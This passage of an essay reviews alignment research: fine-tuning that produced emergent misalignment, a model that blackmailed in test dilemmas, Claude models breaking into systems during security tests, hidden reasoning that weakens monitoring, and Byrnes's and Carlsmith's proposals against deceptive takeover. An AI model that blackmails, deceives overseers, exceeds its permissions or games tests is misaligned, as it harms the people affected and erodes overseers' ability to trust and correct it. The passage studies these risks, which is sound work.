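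The team thinks the original problem came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, so that in an unfamiliar role the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. As this would predict, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. The team then generated documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and trained on them. In a separate experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail and many just showed an AI getting through an awkward conversation.

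These gains lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The team does not believe the gains would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. That limit resembles Byrnes's worry about an AI's childhood.

### How far good training carries over

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

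The two reports are compatible. Training on the imitation dilemmas generalised poorly, and Kutasov's team found better data by trying many versions and keeping what worked, though they say they don't fully understand why it did. Some training evidently carries over to very different situations, but developers can't yet tell in advance which training will.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

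The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, for which it had deliberately switched off some safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The invented dilemmas test for something close to the second fault, so good results on them did not mean that developers had removed it.

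Checking why a model behaved well may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who rely on reading that reasoning will learn less from it.

### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

The effects of training can also spread further than anyone intends. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

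*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the researchers' model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. So the code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and what it implied about the person writing it seemed to matter.

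Later researchers got higher rates of misaligned answers by fine-tuning models on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three such models, trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 unrelated prompts, they gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time.

Nadaf looked for the cause inside a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same passages twice, once after text describing the speaker as reckless and once after text describing the speaker as careful. The difference in its internal activity gave a pattern for recklessness, and the patterns from four unrelated topics overlapped heavily. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. Blocking the shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced that rate to zero, while blocking a random pattern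 of the same size left it unchanged. Adding the shared pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned on the bad advice caused up to 45.4 per cent of its answers to be misaligned.

The bad advice therefore seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model could already represent. However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment did not show how to teach a narrow behaviour without changing the model's wider behaviour. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security-course framing. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8 per cent for the educational version.

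Other results suggest that some of the effect has more ordinary causes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human-written answers to online chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones produced some. Further training on almost anything may undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

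The supposed cure has had similar trouble. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples reversed the damage almost immediately, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained much of the recovery. Once the lengths were matched, the models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open models on thirteen datasets, with harmless versions for comparison, and finds no clear link between susceptibility and size.

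Emergent misalignment and the advice experiment seem to involve the same process, with opposite results. In both, training on one kind of conversation changed behaviour in very different situations, apparently because the examples implied something general about the character behind them. Variety strengthened both effects. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data did more damage when it covered four subjects instead of one, and Kutasov's team found that more varied safety training generalised better. A designer can't assume that training on one kind of situation will change behaviour only there, or that it will change behaviour elsewhere.

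### Training the same model twice

So far, the models compared have had different training. A twin study needs models with the same training, so it can't compare one Claude version with the next. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values that Claude models express in 300,000 conversations, but each model had somewhat different character training. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers repeat the same training with a different random seed, a number that determines a network's initial connections and the order of its training data.

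The closest thing to a twin study is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026). They started with 25 collections of pretraining text and three models pretrained on each, which differed only in their random seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. They then gave each one about 3,200 prompts designed to elicit a harmful answer and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

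They checked whether the models failed on the same prompts. They also attributed 49 per cent of the variance in the models' overall failure rates to the pretraining text, 32 per cent to the particular pretraining run and 19 per cent to the order of the safety examples. The expected correlation between two models' overall rates is the sum of the shares for the factors they have in common.

| What two models have in common, besides the safety examples | Correlation of weak spots | Expected correlation of overall rates |
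|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.81 |
| The same pretraining text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 0.49 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0 |

Chang and colleagues call the models that share a pretraining run identical twins. The models from separate runs are a better match for human twins, who start with the same genes and home but each learn separately. Two models from one pretraining run are more like two copies of one adult taking the same short course.

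On that reading, the models' correlation of 0.49 is almost the same as the correlation twin studies find for altruism. The match is probably a coincidence, because the share of variation due to the text depends on how different the 25 collections were, and its confidence interval runs from 12 to 70 per cent. But half of the human variation includes considerable measurement error, and the models' results should contain much less, since each model gave some 64,000 answers. Even with the same text and the same safety examples, chance had a substantial effect on how often a model gave in.

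Reusing the same seed barely makes models more alike. Chang's team repeated one pretraining run with the same initial connections and the data in the same order, but the new models resembled the original, and each other, hardly more than models with different seeds did. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences that result can grow over a long training run. So saving an AI's initial connections may do little to make models trained from them turn out alike, while copying the AI after pretraining works much better.

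Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of a model's values, and these models had a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. In Chang's experiment, though, separate runs lowered the correlation of weak spots by 0.17 in billion-parameter models, close to the 0.20 in models about a seventh of the size.

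Experiments that repeat only the fine-tuning take less compute, and they also show that the size of an effect varies. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a certain style also made its answers slightly more stereotyped. The increase appeared with all three seeds but ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which used five models and five seeds, the rate of emergent misalignment averaged 18 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. That spread includes differences between models as well as between seeds. One treatment in the same experiments reduced cheating on tests by 28 percentage points on average but increased it in roughly one run in five.

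Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for how fast a model learns, hoping that one would let it learn risky financial advice without becoming more broadly misaligned. None made a meaningful difference. However, the model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how badly it later answered different questions.

None of these studies is big enough to measure rare failures. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pretraining runs of small models and reports that training was highly consistent apart from a few outliers. If one run in a hundred produced a dangerous model, a set of fifty runs would include no dangerous models about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a set of three would include none about 97 per cent of the time.

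### Whether a brain-like AI would learn the same way

Byrnes doubts that we can learn much from language models about how a brain-like AI would turn out. When a model learns in pretraining that the next letter is probably "a", it also becomes more likely to write "a", so predicting what people write and behaving like them are the same skill. These skills are separate in a brain. A girl listening to her father predicts the sounds he will make, but to speak like him she has to send commands to her own tongue and lips, and there is no simple way to convert predicted sounds into those commands.

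He thinks people imitate one another because they want to, like the onlooker who feels a pull to join Ahmed in the ice cream queue. A language model can imitate people without this motive. It learns most of its kindness from human text, and post-training mainly selects among kinds of behaviour it has already learned.

Much of the evidence from language models fits this description. Nadaf found the reckless character in the model before training on bad advice had strengthened it, though the model had already had some post-training. Claude behaved worse under another name. People who learn one bad practice, such as shoddy wiring, don't usually start praising dictators as a result.

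A defender of brain-like approaches could accept all this and still cite Pope's point that brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, since children also pick up speech and manners from the people around them without a reward for every word. If both do learn this way, learners of all kinds may generalise better from reasons and varied examples than from demonstrations of good behaviour.

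Byrnes traces this copying to social drives too. Without them, prediction would give a brain-like AI the concept of kindness but no inclination to be kind, much like a psychopath. If such an AI read the stories in Kutasov's experiment, it would learn how its programmers want an AI to behave and could use that knowledge to deceive them. This seems a good reason not to expect the success with Claude to carry over to brain-like AI. Three million tokens of good advice may be enough to bring out a character that a model has already learned from human text, but a brain-like AI without social drives would have no such character.

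If Byrnes is right, emergent misalignment is also weaker evidence against brain-like AI than it appears. A system that hasn't learned about villains from fiction might learn to write bad code without learning worse behavior. It could still be ruthless, but for the reasons Byrnes gives.

Developers who train a system on something close to their test can make it pass without improving its behaviour elsewhere, however the system acquires its values. They can then no longer use that test to notice the problem.

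Brain-like AI would probably also vary between training runs, since it too would be a large network in which small differences can grow. It might vary even more than a language model does, because it would choose many of its own experiences. Two copies of a language model read the same pretraining text whatever they have learned so far, but a brain-like AI that enjoyed its first conversation might seek out a second, while another copy played chess instead. However, the copies would keep receiving rewards from the same drives for as long as they kept learning, which could make them more alike again. Experiments on language models can't show which effect would be stronger, because language models don't choose their pretraining text and have no drives to correct what they learn.

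## Byrnes's 2026 proposal for human-like social drives in AI

Someone would have to choose the drives that a brain-like AI would need in order to care about anyone. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is the most developed attempt to do so. He imagines that a research group has already built a brain-like AGI that is ruthless, lies when lying brings reward, and covers its tracks. The programmers know this and ask him what reward function they should write instead. He assumes that attempts to halt AI development have failed and that other groups will catch up within a year or two at most, so the programmers have little time. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" as opposed to "super-doomed".

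### Four social rewards

Byrnes thinks the compassion circuit in the story of Anna and Tom produces four kinds of reward. Which one a person gets depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether the other person is thinking about them at the time.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their pain feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you and bad when they are displeased |
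| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their pain feels good | Provocation Reward: it feels good to annoy them |

When Tom scrapes his knee, Sympathy Reward makes Anna unhappy. When he looks at her drawing and smiles, she gets Approval Reward.

Byrnes would leave both hostile rewards out of an AI, most simply by keeping the friend-or-enemy signal always positive. He thinks sympathy for victims would still give the AI enough reason to stop bullies. But the circuit works by briefly simulating what another person feels, and an AI that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly. Designers might therefore have to keep a little spite, perhaps only during training.

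One commenter doubted that anyone could separate the friendly half of human social drives from the hostile half, and expected more capable systems to resist the attempt. Whether the two can be separated depends on neurons that nobody has identified. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes guesses that two groups of cells in the hypothalamus represent "friend" and "enemy" and inhibit each other, much as separate groups signal hunger and fullness. If he is right, a designer could leave one group out fairly cleanly.

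### Why sympathy alone could lead to forced bliss

Sympathy Reward makes an agent want people to feel more pleasure and less pain. If a very powerful AI wanted nothing else, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes would hate either future, and he thinks most other people would too.

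People feel a weak form of the same temptation. *Social drives 1* gives the example of slipping a hypothetical perfect antidepressant into the drink of an unhappy friend who has refused to take it. Doctors who lobotomised patients may have acted partly from sympathy. Most people resist such impulses, and Byrnes attributes this restraint to Approval Reward.

Approval Reward begins in real encounters but spreads to imagined ones. A woman who is alone can feel proud or ashamed when she imagines what her friends would think of her. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes applies this to someone saving up for a car. He thinks the saver usually enjoys saving now, rather than just enduring it for a benefit in three months, because they are proud of being disciplined and tell their friends how the plan is going. He hopes that an AI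 with this drive would be proud of being honest and respecting people's choices, and would therefore let people make their own choices even when those choices leave them unhappy.

Simply rewarding an AI for good behaviour would not have this effect. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following rules, which is compatible with breaking them when she is out of the room. Human Approval Reward, by contrast, responds to a person's own thoughts, including thoughts about what they want, so the wish to cheat can feel shameful even if nobody will ever find out.

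Giving the AI a better goal than pleasure would also prevent forced bliss, but Byrnes doesn't know how to install a complicated goal, such as whatever people would want if they knew more. The goals he could install have other problems. An AI that wants people to be pleased with its answers today will flatter them, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to take over the world and alter their minds.

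### Two routes to pride

Approval Reward doesn't determine what the AI will be proud of. Byrnes explains how people come to be proud of particular things through the example of a man named Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

In the person-first route, Bob admires his best friends and favourite celebrities, who love wine. His friends therefore warm to him when he talks about it, which gives him Approval Reward. Later, he gets this reward just from imagining their reaction. In the desire-first route, Bob starts with an unusually strong inborn liking for wine, which over time becomes part of how he sees himself.

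Byrnes suggests two ways this could happen. Bob may find it exciting to hear somebody talk enthusiastically about wine, and the excitement may turn into admiration for that person. Approval Reward then makes him want to be someone such people would admire. Or his own pleasure in wine may carry over into his sense of what his listeners feel, so that sharing his interest is rewarding in itself. Byrnes used to describe this carry-over as a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. That would be a problem for the design, because a clever AI would soon correct the mistake. He now leans towards thinking it is cross-talk between thoughts, which could persist however much the AI learned. He is still quite uncertain about this.

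The desire-first route could help with alignment because an AI's pride can be about something different from the inborn liking that produced it. If the two were always about the same thing, a designer who could build in the liking would have no need to add the pride. Byrnes would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These would not make it any safer by themselves, because any capable agent has reason to avoid confusion. In some people, however, he thinks they grow into pride in being honest and clear with others, and an AI with that pride would be much safer. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way.

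Byrnes trusts the person-first route less. Developers could choose whom the AI admires, but not which of that person's reactions it learns from. Suppose it wants the approval of a man named Hugh, who approves both when the AI is honest and when it only seems honest. The AI is rewarded whenever Hugh approves, whether or not it was honest, so it will probably learn to win his approval by whatever means work. Developers might try to freeze its motives after it had learned honesty but before it had discovered deceit. Byrnes doubts that it would learn them in that order, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AI appears to him, and an AI that is good at prediction would learn that first.

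Byrnes would still have the AI want some approval from real people. The AI is supposed to share its conclusions with them, and wanting their approval can also lead to respect for fairness. He admits that balancing these motives would be messy.

There is little evidence for the desire-first route beyond Byrnes's observations of himself and people like him, and exceptions are easy to find. Isaac Newton almost certainly had the urge to understand things, yet he kept his calculus largely unpublished for decades and then secretly drafted the official report that took his side against Leibniz. A love of understanding may produce honesty only when combined with other drives, which a designer would also have to find and copy.

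### Copying a chosen temperament

Byrnes has in mind an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not change anything. It would think about how to protect the world from out-of-control AI and tell people its conclusions, even unwelcome ones. It needs to be disagreeable because most people's idea of being helpful includes letting an argument drop, and an AI that was helpful in this way might object to a fatal plan once and then let people go ahead with it.

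Human diversity is an advantage for this design, because Byrnes wants to pick a temperament that he thinks suits the job and work out what produces it. The objection to brain-like alignment depends on treating an AI as a random draw from a population that includes torturers. Byrnes admits he is proposing to copy part of his own temperament, and that familiarity probably makes the idea appeal to him more. He also thinks that disproportionately many of the people doing good work on AI safety share this trait. But he acknowledges that disagreeable nerds don't agree with one another, so the temperament evidently doesn't guarantee correct answers.

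To copy a temperament, a designer has to know which settings produce it. Byrnes therefore plans to review personality research and try to explain differences between people by the strengths of their inborn drives. He offers some early, low-confidence guesses in his comments on *Social drives 2*. One reader there reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others but being extremely sensitive to what people thought of them. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel guilt without recognising it, and linked the sensitivity to narcissistic personality disorder. He suspects that this disorder comes from an unusually strong bodily reaction to other people's attention, which would strengthen all the effects of Approval Reward. One self-description is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, a person can strongly want approval without feeling much sympathy, and a designer would have to set the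 strength of both correctly.

A commenter on the 2026 proposal warned Byrnes that research linking personality to genes and neurons is sparse, and that he might have to start almost from scratch. Twin studies have found that genes influence altruism, which supports his general approach, but they don't identify the drives involved.

Even if Byrnes succeeds, the plan could fail in other ways. People may ignore the AI's warnings. The AI may also care so much about the future that it escapes and acts on its own, or so little that it doesn't work on the right problems. Byrnes thinks there is a middle ground because some humans seem to occupy it. He says he wants the future to go well, enjoys working things out and would be terrified to be dictator of the universe. He calls the nerd his favourite plan, but also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

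Byrnes likes the alternatives less. An obedient assistant would probably become a flatterer. An AI that dealt with the danger on its own could act faster than one that had to persuade people, but it would also decide what kind of future everyone got, so its values would have to be much closer to perfect. Even the drives he considers irrelevant to safety, such as those behind love and laughter, could then matter a great deal, because the future might lack whatever the AI didn't value.

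### Three ingredients

Such an AI would first need concepts of human emotions that the reward function can locate inside the learning subsystem. Turner's argument about learned concepts applies here, since nobody can know in advance where the AI will store its concept of sadness. One solution is to copy the brain by giving the AI emotions of its own, from which its predictors would learn as Anna's learned from her own pain. Programmers could instead show the AI a great many videos of people, then search its internal workings for the concepts that track human feelings and label them. Byrnes leans towards labelling. He thinks writing the concepts by hand would probably make no sense, because a concept of sadness consists mostly of its connections to faces, situations and everything else the AI has learned.

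The AI also has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Byrnes sees no plausible alternative to the brain's method, in which crude detectors direct attention to people. He would probably add a small reward for paying attention to them.

Finally, these thoughts have to trigger the social rewards. The AI can learn sympathy from videos but not the wish for approval, because nobody in a video is reacting to the AI. It would need live conversation to learn that wish, in which a person sets a problem, the AI solves it and the person is pleased.

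Byrnes thinks the project would benefit from a complete, working model of human emotions, which nobody has. He doesn't know how to get one soon or whether the existing fragments would be enough. He concedes that nobody who understood AI but had never met a human would come up with this design. The AI's honesty would depend on a social drive, a separate dislike of confusion, and poorly understood interactions between them. This alarms him because such an ad hoc design might fail under new conditions. But it also encourages him, because there may be a simpler principle behind it that would suggest better designs.

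### Good conduct and the chance of being caught

Byrnes presents the main objections as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, and that this stops him only because he could conceivably be caught. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate when they have roughly equal power and can shame one another, but would fail for an AI with far more power than anyone else. An AI that wanted admiration could also brainwash people into admiring it.

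The optimist replies that people also care about the approval of those who can't give it. They may wonder what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, but they don't try to brainwash these figures. Byrnes notices that he dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. He is also happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is confident that he is right. So he seems to be protecting his self-image as honest and correct more than his reputation. By contrast, a ruthless AI that only feared being caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

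One commenter pointed out that even this kind of confidence may include an expectation that others will eventually come round. Byrnes has also spent his whole life among people who could catch him, so it is unclear whether his pride would last forever without them or need an occasional reminder. Under the learning rule from the story of Anna and Tom, an expectation of shame will fade if nothing ever confirms it.

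The pessimist says that this happens to people too when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's jailing of opponents without trial may count against that view, and he also had to consider voters and neighbouring states, as an all-powerful AI would not. The optimist's better suggestion is that if human decency needs occasional contact with people who can object, researchers could find and adjust the mechanism responsible. Byrnes concludes that some pride in virtue can survive extreme differences in power, but only in the right kind of setup, and he looks to the desire-first route to provide it.

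### When goals about outcomes crowd out virtues

An AI with both rewards would want certain outcomes, such as happy people, and also want to act well. The pessimist fears that the desire for outcomes would eventually override the desire to act well. For example, an AI that wanted universal bliss but also respected social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed it to force bliss on people, perhaps without consciously intending to.

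The optimist answers that an AI clever enough to do this would notice the pattern and, if it cared about its character, disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. The pessimist objects that Byrnes is being inconsistent, since virtues were supposed to be safe because they don't aim at distant outcomes. The optimist suggests that the AI could think of its life as a story in which it treats people well now and helps bring about a good future. Even so, the two aims would sometimes conflict, and Byrnes claims only that the plan might work.

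Byrnes has a more definite argument about the strength of sympathy. If it is extremely strong, the AI forces bliss on everyone, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect. He infers that somewhere in between it should do some good without overriding everything else, but he doesn't know where that range is.

A simple model shows that the range may not exist. Let s be the strength of sympathy. Suppose that ordinary help gives people b units of pleasure and costs the AI c in effort, while forced bliss gives them B units and costs the AI P in lost pride. The AI will help people if s × b is greater than c, and will reject forced bliss if s × B is less than P. A suitable strength therefore has to satisfy

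c/b < s < P/B.

Suppose b and c are 1 and P is 1,000. If the AI is weak and could force only 10 units of pleasure on people, any s between 1 and 100 works. If it becomes powerful enough to force 10,000 units on them, s has to be both above 1 and below 0.1, which is impossible. The range of workable values shrinks as the AI's power grows, unless the loss of pride grows too. That loss might grow if the AI felt a thousand times worse about overriding a thousand people than about overriding one, but human shame doesn't seem to increase in proportion to the number of people. The problem would be solved if the AI refused to override people regardless of how much pleasure was at stake.

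Very strong sympathy could also make someone less likely to help. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes notes that the worse another person's suffering makes someone feel, the more tempting it is to shut that person out.

### Value drift

The labelled concepts of emotion lead to a problem that Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. The AI learns its gut reactions from a signal that marks situations as good or bad. If the signal keeps updating these reactions, the AI will eventually encounter new technology for which the signal is wrong. For example, a signal that depends on smiling faces would also reward the AI for filling a computer with smiling animations. If the updates stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer apply to the things they once did.

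Developers face a similar dilemma over values. If they don't lock in a value such as opposition to torture, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock it in, they rule out moral progress and may make the AI brittle. Byrnes says he kept rejecting one approach because of one half of a dilemma and the next because of the other half. He now thinks both dilemmas are facts of life that humanity would face even without AI. Where developers have to choose, he mostly favours letting the AI keep learning without locking in its values, since people already live this way.

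The nerd would postpone part of the problem, because it would think about new technologies before anybody built them. But thinking hard about philosophy could also change its concepts. For the rest of the problem, Byrnes relies on the AI's foresight to preserve the values it cares about.

This fits awkwardly with his account of Approval Reward. He argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that people mostly want to have whatever desires would impress their friends and idols, so they are comfortable changing if the people they admire would approve. An AI with this drive would have no special reason to preserve its values. The motive to preserve them would have to come mainly from its goals about outcomes, which Approval Reward is meant to restrain.

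One commenter suggested an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead and rejects any series that would end in something like torture, while still giving some weight to human feedback. This could keep the AI from gradually becoming cruel, provided that it looks far enough ahead while it still objects to cruelty.

Another commenter questioned whether AI needs human-like drives at all, citing a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley for AIs that strongly dislike risk. Such an AI would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on ruling the world, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied with an example in which a company asks the AI how to stop a rival's dangerous system. In this example, rebelling has a 50 per cent chance of making the AI ruler of the universe and otherwise ends in catastrophe. Honest advice prevents catastrophe and earns the AI $500, but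 only if people accept it. If they are less than 50 per cent likely to accept it, the AI does better by rebelling than by being honest, however much it dislikes risk. Bad but appealing advice earns the $500 for certain, so a cautious AI may well prefer it.

The commenter answered that people could let the AI carry out its plans without checking them. Byrnes objected that the AI would then be free to take whatever it wanted, so its values would matter after all. The commenter conceded the flaw but still expected the approach to work.

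### How much human track records can prove

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of argument for the safety of an AI with social instincts. The easy kind relies on human track records, but it applies only to an AI entirely within the range of human variation. The hard kind, which is the only one that will be available, relies on understanding how drives and experience produce values.

Byrnes's design leaves out spite and probably love and loneliness, and he hopes researchers can make the AI more devoted to truth than any human. The AI would also think perhaps a hundred times faster than he does. These changes may all be improvements, but each makes human behaviour a poorer guide to what the AI will do. Even a temperament that occurs in humans has a shorter track record if it is rare. Selecting the most caring person in a thousand, as in the ten-bits argument, leaves few people to study and hardly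 any who have held great power.

Human reliability is therefore weaker evidence than the defenders of brain-like alignment tend to suppose. Let q be the probability that the human mechanism works in the AI much as it does in people, h the share of people in whom it produces real concern for others, and u the chance that the AI turns out well if the mechanism doesn't carry over. Then

P(the AI cares about people) = q × h + (1 − q) × u.

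If q is 0.5, h is 0.95 and u is 0.1, the probability is 52.5 per cent. If psychopathy is rarer than people thought and h rises to 0.99, the probability rises only to 54.5 per cent. If h stays at 0.95 but better neuroscience raises q to 0.6, the probability rises to 61 per cent. The numbers are invented, but unless q is already close to 1, designers have much more to gain from understanding the mechanism than from better statistics about people.

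The formula also weakens the objection from human diversity. If the human success rate is weak evidence about an AI, so is the human failure rate, and a designer could choose settings that rarely or never fail. Byrnes often argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs can too. That is a good reason to think the problem has a solution, but it gives no probability that a particular design will work.

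### Carlsmith on how human-like a safe AI has to be

These gaps would matter less if an AI could be safe without closely resembling a human. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it could. He is responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect today's training methods to produce AIs with strange drives, and a superintelligence with such drives to create a worthless world. Carlsmith accepts that an AI would need almost exactly the right values if it were to optimise the whole future. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do things like resist shutdown, and that these motives don't need to be as exact.

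Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI will behave oddly in those cases, but it may never meet one that matters. Two honest people can likewise disagree about bizarre hypothetical lies and still both be trustworthy. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition, where a program with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still identify nearly all cats correctly. If the program instead searches for the most catlike image possible, small errors in the concept matter much more. He hopes that a refusal to lie would filter out dishonest actions, as in the first task, rather than make the AI search for the most honest action imaginable.

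If Byrnes is right, much of the diversity in human values would be harmless in an AI. A Norwegian Lutheran and a Brazilian atheist would design very different ideal worlds, but both would probably refuse to poison a city to achieve theirs. The claim that a powerful AI's values must fall within tight limits would then be much more plausible for the outcomes it pursues than for the actions it rules out.

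Resembling a human wouldn't guarantee safety either. Carlsmith notes that an AI with enough ways to take power may find one that breaks none of its rules, even if those rules match human moral ideals perfectly. Absolute prohibitions have problems too, and he expects the rules to need limited weight. With too little weight, the AI will break them when enough is at stake, and with too much, it will be too cautious to be useful. Byrnes faces the same difficulty in setting the strength of sympathy. Carlsmith agrees that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in an AI smarter than humans.

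Carlsmith and Byrnes both want motives about actions to restrain goals about outcomes, but they have different kinds of AI in mind. Carlsmith writes mainly about AIs that learn concepts such as honesty from human text early in training. He focuses on systems of intermediate ability, for which developers can still block many routes to power. Such an AI might refuse to rebel partly because it would probably fail. Byrnes assumes that a brain-like AGI would soon be able to take over if it wanted to, so its pride in being honest would have to be enough to stop it when rebellion was almost certain to succeed.
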